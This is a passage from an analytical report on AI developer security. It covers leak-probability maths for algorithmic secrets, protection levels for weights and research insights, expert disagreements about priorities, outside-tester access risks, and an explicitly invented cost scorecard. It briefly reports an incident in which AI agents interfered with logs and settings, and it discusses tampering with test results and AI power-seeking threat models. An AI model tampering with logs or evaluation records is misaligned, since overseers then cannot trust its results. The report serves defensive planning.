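For an attacker who takes over Dr Chen's account, the largest change comes between ISL1, where the attacker can read the recipe, and ISL2, where the account holds only a summary. Moving from ISL1 to ISL2 is one of the easiest steps on the scale, since it requires little more than managers sharing less.

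The higher levels are meant to stop attackers who can do more than take over one account. At ISL3, an insider who keeps asking other teams for information leaves a trail and may set off an alert. At ISL4, an attacker who fully controls every server on Dr Chen's team can't decrypt the recipe. At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a spy agency needs a separate operation for each compartment.

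None of these barriers stops a member of the recipe team from describing the recipe to someone else. The upper levels therefore add vetting, limits on travel and, at ISL5, possibly on-site housing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that a planted employee would still be hard to detect.

Compartments can also fail gradually. Ten summaries that are each harmless alone may together reveal most of a recipe, especially to an expert who knows what is missing. An AI assistant that can read every compartment removes all the barriers between them at once. ISL4 bans assistants that run on an outside company's servers, but an internal one still needs the same access limits as the person using it.

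### The chance that somebody leaks

Suppose *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* of leaking it within a year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| People who know the secret | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
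| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each year, a secret that 200 people know is more likely than not to leak within a year. Greenblatt's target for weights allows a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years. To meet the same target for a secret, a developer could tell only 10 to 22 people, even if nobody broke into its computers.

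The formula also shows how compartments reduce the expected loss. Suppose 200 people each know the same ten secrets. There is a 63% chance of a leak in a year, and any leaker could give away all ten. If the company instead divides the people into ten groups of 20 and tells each group a different secret, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%. But each secret has a 10% chance of getting out, and the expected number lost in a year falls from as many as six to about one.

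People don't really act independently, because friends follow one another to a new employer, and a recruiter who has hired one member of a team will probably call the rest. When a judge first dismissed xAI's suit, she noted that it relied on eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The timing suggests that their decisions to leave may have been linked, though it doesn't by itself suggest that any of them leaked anything.

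Such links can make the formula overstate the chance of a leak. If the 200 people formed 20 teams whose members always leaked together, the chance of any leak would be only 10%. But each leak would come from ten people, who together could probably explain far more than one person could.

Shared systems create the opposite error. If there is a 5% chance that somebody breaks into the chat system where everyone discusses the secret, the overall risk for 20 people rises from 10% to 14%, and telling fewer people can't bring it below 5%.

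The average also hides differences between people. If ten employees each have a 10% chance of leaking and the other 190 have almost none, the average is still 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is 65%, close to the earlier figure. But removing access from those ten would eliminate nearly all the risk, while removing it from ten people at random would hardly reduce it. This is a good reason to monitor people who are about to leave, as long as the company can identify them.

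### What the AI 2027 forecast predicted

The 0.5% rate is hard to verify. Dean (2025) uses a similar number in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI development scenario AI 2027. He assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access to a leading US company's secrets are spies or under coercion, which he says is roughly consistent with the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. That is the share of staff compromised at a given time, not a yearly chance of leaking. It also leaves out people who leak through carelessness or by changing jobs, so the total rate could be considerably higher.

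Dean grades weights and secrets separately, as RAND later did, but defines each grade with numerical thresholds. A company reaches a given level for secrets if it has a 95% chance of withstanding the matching class of attacker, meaning that no more than 1 of the 10 most important kilobytes of information from the past month leaks. For weights, the attacker must fail to steal the model in under two months.

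This definition specifies an attacker, a probability and a quantity, as a good measure should. However, somebody has to decide which 10 kilobytes matter most, and the most valuable fact might take up only 50 bytes. The measure also excludes secrets more than a month old, some of which stay valuable for years.

Dean estimated that about 1,000 people at a leading US company had broad access to its secrets, and expected about 2,000 through 2026. He thought the share of these people who were compromised would peak in 2026 at 1%, or around 20 people. At the time of writing, he judged that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain an important secret. The size of the bribe needed is a measure of how difficult theft is, and $5,000 is worryingly low, at half the budget of RAND's second-weakest attacker class.

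He also wrote that stealing secrets requires about a million times less data than stealing weights. His own figures, 1 kilobyte for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, give a ratio of two billion, so he understated the difference.

Only part of the forecast can be checked so far. Dean expected companies to start restricting high-capacity connections out of their data centres in 2026. Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025, a month after the forecast appeared, so at least one company started earlier than he expected.

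On secrets, he thought US companies were unlikely to tighten office and employee security much before the end of 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the lowest levels and could probably begin to implement ISL3. This fits his forecast, but it is based on their impression, not a survey. No public figures exist for how many people at each company know its main secrets, or how many of those people are compromised.

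In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading US model early in 2027. The US company then cuts the number of people with access to its latest secrets to 200, and later to about 100. At a compromised share of 0.5%, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the 200 is compromised, which is consistent with Dean's view that one spy would probably remain. He doesn't expect secrets to have the highest level of protection until 2028.

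### How much lead a leaked secret costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to estimate the damage from any particular theft and leave companies to decide which secrets are worth protecting. But they cite a figure that makes a rough estimate possible. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved, about every eight months, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

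At that rate, a secret that doubles efficiency is worth about eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and one that improves efficiency by 10% is worth about one month. In general, a secret that improves efficiency by a factor of *g* is worth *h* × log₂ *g* months, where *h* is the halving time in months.

A theft can't always cost the developer that much. If the rival would have discovered the technique alone in five months, stealing it saves at most five months. The rival also needs time to put a stolen technique into practice. If it would take *T* months to discover the secret and *d* months to start using a stolen copy, then:

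lead lost = the smaller of *h* × log₂ *g* and *T* − *d*

If *d* is larger than *T*, the theft gains the rival nothing. The secrets and times in this table are invented.

| Secret | Efficiency gain | Worth at eight months per doubling | Months to discover alone | Months to put into use | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning trick | 1.1 times | 1.1 months | 3 | 1 | 1.1 months |
| Way of cleaning data | 1.5 times | 4.7 months | 12 | 3 | 4.7 months |
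| Architecture that rivals are close to finding | 2 times | 8 months | 6 | 4 | 2 months |
| Architecture that nobody else expects | 2 times | 8 months | 18 | 4 | 8 months |

The two architectures are equally good, but one is worth four times as much to a thief. A developer that ranked its secrets only by how much they improve its models would protect both equally. The loss also shrinks as a secret ages. If the unexpected architecture leaked a year later, the rival would have been only six months from finding it, and the developer would lose two months instead of eight. Protection therefore matters most soon after a discovery, when researchers are also most eager to talk about it.

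The halving time is the least reliable number in the calculation. It is an average for a period that ended in 2023, and progress may well have sped up since then as AI systems took on more of the research. If the halving time were four months, a doubling would be worth only four months. Rivals would presumably also need less time to make the same discovery.

The eight-month estimate also depends on the rival's supply of computing power staying the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms have added a further factor of about three a year. A rival that kept up with both trends would increase its effective computing power 15-fold in a year, so it would gain a factor of two in about three months without stealing anything. On these estimates, eight months is too high even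 for the unexpected architecture.

But the formula could underestimate the loss if the secret speeds up research. A rival that steals a better way of training models might use the resulting models to make further discoveries, and would still have those discoveries after the original secret became common knowledge. The formula could also underestimate the loss if the thief sells the secret to several rivals.

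Whether a rival can use the secret depends on what it already has. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A stolen recipe might have saved DeepSeek many of the experiments, but a company without the hardware couldn't have followed it.

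A developer can combine its estimates of exposure and loss to get an expected loss. Suppose it would lose eight months if the unexpected architecture leaked to a rival who could use it, and there is a 50% chance that whoever gets it can use it. If 200 people know the secret and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it soon, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and the expected loss is 0.63 × 0.5 × 8, or about 2.5 months. If only 20 people know it, the expected loss is about 12 days. The difference is roughly the most delay the developer should accept in its own research to keep the number at 20.

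### Why a leak may never come to light

A secret may leak in a conversation that nobody logs. A rival that later uses the same technique may have discovered it independently, as often happens when many people work on the same problems.

A rival's sudden success is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its secret has leaked, and a rival then announces the same technique within three months. If the chance of such an announcement is 80% with a leak and 30% without one, the probability of a leak rises only to 40%.

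A security team's report of "no known leaks" is even weaker evidence, even when it is true. If the chance of a leak during the year was 63%, and the developer would notice only one leak in five, a year with no sign of a leak lowers the estimate only to 58%.

The ISL4 list includes two ways to improve the odds of noticing a leak. One is to put a different hidden mark in each person's copy of a document. The other is the canary trap, in which the company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, and watches for any version to appear elsewhere. Both can identify the source of a leaked document. They work less well against someone who explains the idea from memory, because the mark disappears and the altered setting may never come up. The company also has to make sure its own engineers don't train a model with the wrong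 setting.

Since the developer can't count leaks, it has to infer its success from things it can count. The simplest is the number of people who could explain each important secret well enough for a rival to use it. An access list gives a starting point, but it omits people who learned the secret in conversation. A better method is to ask a random sample of employees, in confidence, which projects they could describe.

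The developer could also test how easily its staff reveal secrets. It would tell them that such tests take place, give some of them a harmless piece of information marked as secret, and later send testers posing as recruiters or fellow researchers. If 6 out of 40 people revealed the information, the estimated rate would be 15% per approach. If about 5% of staff receive a real approach each year, then *p* from this source alone is 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75%, and the chance of at least one leak among 200 people is 78%.

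The test included only 40 people, so the true rate per approach could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. The 5% is also a guess, because employees who don't realise somebody is questioning them can't report it.

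## Which problem to put first, and what protection costs

AI developers don't have enough money, staff and patience to protect their weights, test results and research ideas equally well, so they have to decide which to protect first. Security researchers and commentators disagree about the order, partly because they have different expectations about how AI will develop and partly because they want to prevent different losses.

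### Weights first

Clymer, in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), sets out a plan for an imaginary developer whose only aim is to stop AI systems, or people who control them, from seizing power from democratic governments. The plan puts weights ahead of secrets for two reasons. Weights are easier to protect because no employee can recite them. And once models are good at AI research, a thief who takes the weights may also get a factory for producing new secrets on demand. (Clymer reads about security as a hobby and warns readers not to rely too heavily on this part.)

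How much work a thief could get out of a stolen model would depend on the thief's computing power. A thief with a tenth of the developer's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies.

Greenblatt replied that the plan gave security too little priority. He wants weights to have protection that can withstand state attackers by the time AI makes AI research ten times as fast. Soon afterwards, he wants the same level of protection for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised internal use. Such use could include a foreign government secretly running the model on the developer's own computers to design weapons. The weights would stay on those computers, so a developer that measured only how long they would take to steal would miss the problem.

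Greenblatt and Clymer agree on the order but not on the urgency. Greenblatt pointed out that "ten times as fast" could refer to progress or to the labour behind it. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research, ten times the labour might produce much less than ten times the progress, and the strictest security would be less urgent. He would still want that security, because he considers even a tenfold increase in labour drastic.

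Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, also puts weights first, mainly because of the cost of protecting anything else. Most people who use a model, including the company's own researchers, never need direct access to its weights, so a developer can restrict that access without stopping work. He suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, though some are probably worth protecting for a while.

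Brundage asks only that stealing a model cost much more than building a similar one, not that security be perfect. That gives a measure of difficulty a usable target, but it might not deter every state. A country that can't buy enough chips may be unable to build the model at any price, and would then be willing to pay more to steal it than its developer spent training it.

### Secrets first

Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately, because American companies were already discovering the techniques behind much more powerful models. He expected those techniques to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would not have helped China much, so the strictest protection for weights could wait a few years, although preparations had to start right away.

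Aschenbrenner and Clymer both think weights will matter most once models can automate AI research. They differ on what to protect before then, and the answer depends on whether secrets discovered years earlier will still be worth stealing. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, a tenfold advantage in efficiency equals about 27 months of progress and a hundredfold advantage about 53. But Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of language model. Rivals may be catching up on their own, in which case few secrets can be worth two years of progress, or they may be catching up because secrets leak, in which case Aschenbrenner was right to worry about them.

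Aschenbrenner also disagrees with Brundage about whether a company can keep its secrets. He thinks only dozens of people need the main details of a given breakthrough, although more need the general idea. He cites trading firms, which keep their advantage even though people he spoke to said an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. This is encouraging but anecdotal, and firms that lost their secrets are less likely to have survived to be cited as examples.

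Whether Aschenbrenner's optimism or Brundage's doubts are more reasonable depends on how many people have to know a secret for the work to continue. At a leak rate of 0.5% per person per year, a secret known to 30 people has a 14% chance of leaking within a year, which would make Aschenbrenner's optimism reasonable. If 1,000 people know it, the chance rises to 99%, which would justify Brundage's doubts.

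### The case for test results

Banerjee and Aarne argue that industry and government neglect integrity, whereas companies already have a strong reason to prevent outages, which immediately cost them revenue. Companies seem to have even less incentive to protect the integrity of test results than that of models, because a falsely reassuring result lets them release a product sooner.

Neglect is a reason to expect easy improvements, but it doesn't show that the problem is large. Its size depends on how often somebody would alter a result used to make a decision. The July 2026 incident showed that AI agents will interfere with logs and settings, but nobody has shown that the agents changed a decision. Still, some first steps take very little effort. A developer can send hashes of its test records to outsiders without slowing anybody's research, so even someone who considers tampering the least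 serious of the three problems could sensibly start there.

### Outside testers need access

Independent testing makes it harder for a developer to falsify results, but it also gives more people access to sensitive systems. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of different kinds of access, drawing on three workshops and 39 experts. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the work, and Google supported it. Some of the ratings are below. A dash means no rating.

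| What the tester can use | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Altering the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to prompts | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| The model's internals, read only | High | Medium | – | High |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |

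The ratings are indicative, and every kind of access carries some risk. Letting testers only prompt the model is among the safest options, but it weakens the tests, because testers who can't see how a model works may misjudge why it behaves as it does.

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

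Suppose five testing organisations each hold a copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year. The chance of at least one leak in two years is 9.6%. That is nearly all of the 10% risk allowed at the stricter end of Greenblatt's target, and it doesn't include attacks on the developer itself. If better controls cut the yearly chance to 0.1% per organisation, the two-year total falls to about 1%. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves, test environments that don't allow exports, access limited to the particular test, and credentials that expire automatically. Double-blind testing also limits access, since the evaluator never receives the weights.

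### Compartments leave fewer people to spot mistakes

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI has a "tenting" system, which restricts information about a project to people admitted to it, and that the company used it for work on its o1 model. Brundage points out that such restrictions leave fewer people looking at each research problem, which may slow progress.

Compartments can also make test results less reliable. Suppose ten colleagues can see the settings for a safety test, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing a wrong one. The chance that at least one notices is 65%. If a new compartment leaves only three people with access, that chance drops to 27%. The compartment makes a leak less likely but tampering easier to hide, so the developer should probably give the people who check its tests access to more than one compartment.

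The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about measures that reduce productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular company, which depends on what its secrets are worth. Their views also varied with their backgrounds. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of advanced physical measures such as soundproofing, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

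The burden on a developer rises steeply with the level of protection. The first two insight security levels (ISL1 and ISL2) add little. ISL3 brings noticeable constraints, though many defence contractors already work under similar ones. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how the whole organisation works. At ISL5, for instance, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is especially awkward in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

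### Limits on outgoing data burden a public service

It is hard for a developer to cap outgoing traffic tightly while serving customers, especially if it offers more than text. If customers request 100,000 videos a day at 10 megabytes each, the service must send out a terabyte a day. A cap loose enough to allow this would also allow a terabyte of stolen weights to leave in a day, unless the developer could distinguish them from videos.

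Brundage suggests approving certain kinds of request and response in advance, with a daily volume for each, and carefully reviewing anything that doesn't fit. This would work well for a stable product, but a company that adds features every few weeks would have to keep rewriting the rules or put up with false alarms. Similar rules also make work harder for staff. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's internal systems block internet connections unless somebody has approved them.

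Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new continuous monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The article equates this with a fifth of a computing cluster, which is slightly too high. A company that monitored everything would use 20 units of computing on monitoring for every 100 units of other work, or one-sixth of the total. The share would be smaller if it monitored only its riskiest work.

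### Who pays for a slower developer

Aschenbrenner thinks keeping America's secrets would be worth a 10% slowdown in research. Brundage says a company could not stay competitive if security slowed its research or product development by 50%. Both can be right, as the earlier example of an unexpected new architecture shows. Telling 20 people instead of 200 reduced the expected loss from about 2.5 months of lead to about 12 days, which saved roughly two months. A 10% slowdown for a year loses 1.2 months of progress, so it would be worth accepting, but a 50% slowdown loses six months and would do more damage than the leak.

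The calculation is less favourable for a company that acts alone, because its slowdown helps every competitor, whereas a leak helps only those who get the secret. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, since a slowdown might hurt each company that accepts it but would benefit the country if they all did. But he overstates the benefit of security by comparing a country that keeps 90% of its research speed as an advantage with one that keeps 0% because everything is stolen instantly. In practice, security would stop some thefts and miss others.

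Anthropic now makes a similar argument about its own commitments. In its original safety policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic holds that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own roadmap. The argument is plausible, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will commit first.

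Security at the weakest developer matters most when several developers have similar models. Suppose a state tries to steal from three companies. Two have a 90% chance of stopping it and the third has a 50% chance, so the state has a 60% chance of getting at least one model. Raising one of the stronger companies' chances to 99% lowers the state's chance only to 55%, while raising the weakest company's to 90% lowers it to 27%. Clymer therefore favours protections that other developers can easily copy, and Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared research and free software.

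Secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers can take years to set up, so delay also has drawbacks. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks companies starting from nothing would then face a much greater slowdown. Clymer suggests research into measures, such as upload limits enforced by hardware, that a developer could install quickly if the political will came late.

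### Different levels for different assets

Strict protection for weights mostly affects a limited set of machines, while strict protection for secrets affects conversations, documents, travel and recruitment. This difference helps explain why a developer might choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its secrets, as in the example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

RAND's scheme doesn't allow the reverse combination, ISL4 with WSL2, because each insight level builds on the measures in the weight level of the same number. Stolen weights can reveal some secrets, so a developer that neglected its weights would undermine the protection of its research notes.

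A stolen technique can stay useful for longer than a stolen model. A company that expects to replace its model in six months might reasonably protect a long-lasting technique more strictly than usual, as long as its weight security remains adequate.

### A scorecard for an invented developer

Larkfield and all the numbers about it here are invented. The company has one leading model, makes one major release a year and has a training recipe its rivals lack.

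| | Weights | Test results | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A state running a standard operation (OC4) | An executive who wants to release the model | A rival that approaches staff |
| Period | Two years | One release decision | One year |
| Measure of success | 70% chance that no usable copy gets out | 80% chance that someone with authority notices a decisive change in time | 37% chance that nobody gives the recipe away |
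| Evidence for it | Five outside experts, whose estimates ranged from 40% to 90% | Reviewers found 16 of 20 planted changes | 200 people know the recipe; each has an estimated 0.5% chance of leaking it |
| Measure of difficulty | 125 days to copy out the weights unnoticed | Two people to corrupt | About seven approaches to staff |
| Evidence for it | A red team moved 2 gigabytes a day unnoticed; the smallest useful copy is 250 gigabytes | A review of who can change each step of the test | 6 of 40 staff revealed a harmless "secret" to testers |
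| Present cost | $40 million a year | $2 million a year and two days' delay per release | $5 million a year and 1% of research speed |

The evidence varies in quality. Finding 16 of 20 planted changes gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56 to 94% for the detection rate, and real changes may be better hidden than planted ones. The 70% for weights is only an opinion. The 0.5% leak rate comes from multiplying the 15% of staff who revealed the information in the test by a guess that rivals approach one employee in 30 each year. If they approach one in 15, the rate doubles to 1% and the chance of no leak falls from 37% to 13%.

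The recipe has the lowest success figure, but before deciding where to spend its next dollar, Larkfield also needs to know how much an improvement would cost and how much each loss would hurt.

### Where the next $10 million should go

Larkfield has an extra $10 million to spend over the next two years, enough for one of three projects. These figures are invented too.

- **Weights:** Better storage and tighter traffic limits would raise the chance of stopping the state from 70% to 80%. Larkfield puts the chance of an attempt at 50%, so the chance of theft would fall from 15% to 10%.
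- **Test results:** Outside copies of the records and a full replay of each test would raise the chance of noticing a decisive change from 80% to 95%. With two releases and a 10% chance of an attempt at each, the chance of a false result deciding a release would fall from about 4% to 1%.
- **Recipe:** New compartments would cut the number of people who know it from 200 to 100. The chance of a leak within two years would fall from 87% to 63%. Larkfield thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival could use what it learned, so the chance of a damaging leak would fall from about 43% to 32%.

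The compartments would slow research by another 2%, or about half a month over two years. Larkfield values a month of lead at $100 million, so the slowdown would cost $48 million, nearly five times the project's budget.

The table shows the expected benefit of each project after subtracting any slowdown, but before subtracting the $10 million that each would cost. The losses in the first column are invented.

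| What Larkfield would lose | Weights | Test results | Recipe | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $500 million; false result $500 million; recipe worth eight months of lead | $25 million | $15 million | $45 million | Recipe |
| The same, but rivals are close to finding the recipe, so it is worth two months | $25 million | $15 million | −$25 million | Weights |
| As in the first row, but the model can automate AI research, so its weights are worth $5 billion | $250 million | $15 million | $45 million | Weights |
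| As in the first row, but the model may be dangerous, and harm to the public raises the losses to $2 billion for weights and $5 billion for a false result | $100 million | $150 million | $45 million | Test results |

The first row resembles Aschenbrenner's 2024 view that the secrets were worth more than the current weights. The third resembles Clymer's view of a model that can produce its own secrets. Larkfield's defences and options are the same in both rows. With the first row's other values unchanged, weights would rank above the recipe if their theft cost more than about $900 million, and test results would rank above it if a false result cost more than about $1.5 billion.

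The projects also affect one another. An auditor might need a copy of the weights to replay the tests. If that copy raised the chance of theft by one percentage point, the added risk would cost $20 million in the last row and reduce the benefit of protecting test results to $130 million. That project would still come first, but an enclave that let the auditor replay the tests without receiving the weights would be worth up to $20 million.

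A second $10 million may do Larkfield less good than the first. A second cut in the number of people who know the recipe, from 100 to 50, would prevent about as much damage as the first cut. But if having too few people on the problem slowed the company's research by 5%, the slowdown would cost $120 million, and the second cut would leave Larkfield about $25 million worse off, even before counting the cost of the compartments.

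The last row also depends on whose losses count. If Larkfield counted only its own losses and not harm to the public, the figures in the first row would apply, and protecting test results would come last. A regulator looking at the same scorecard would have good reason to insist on that protection.
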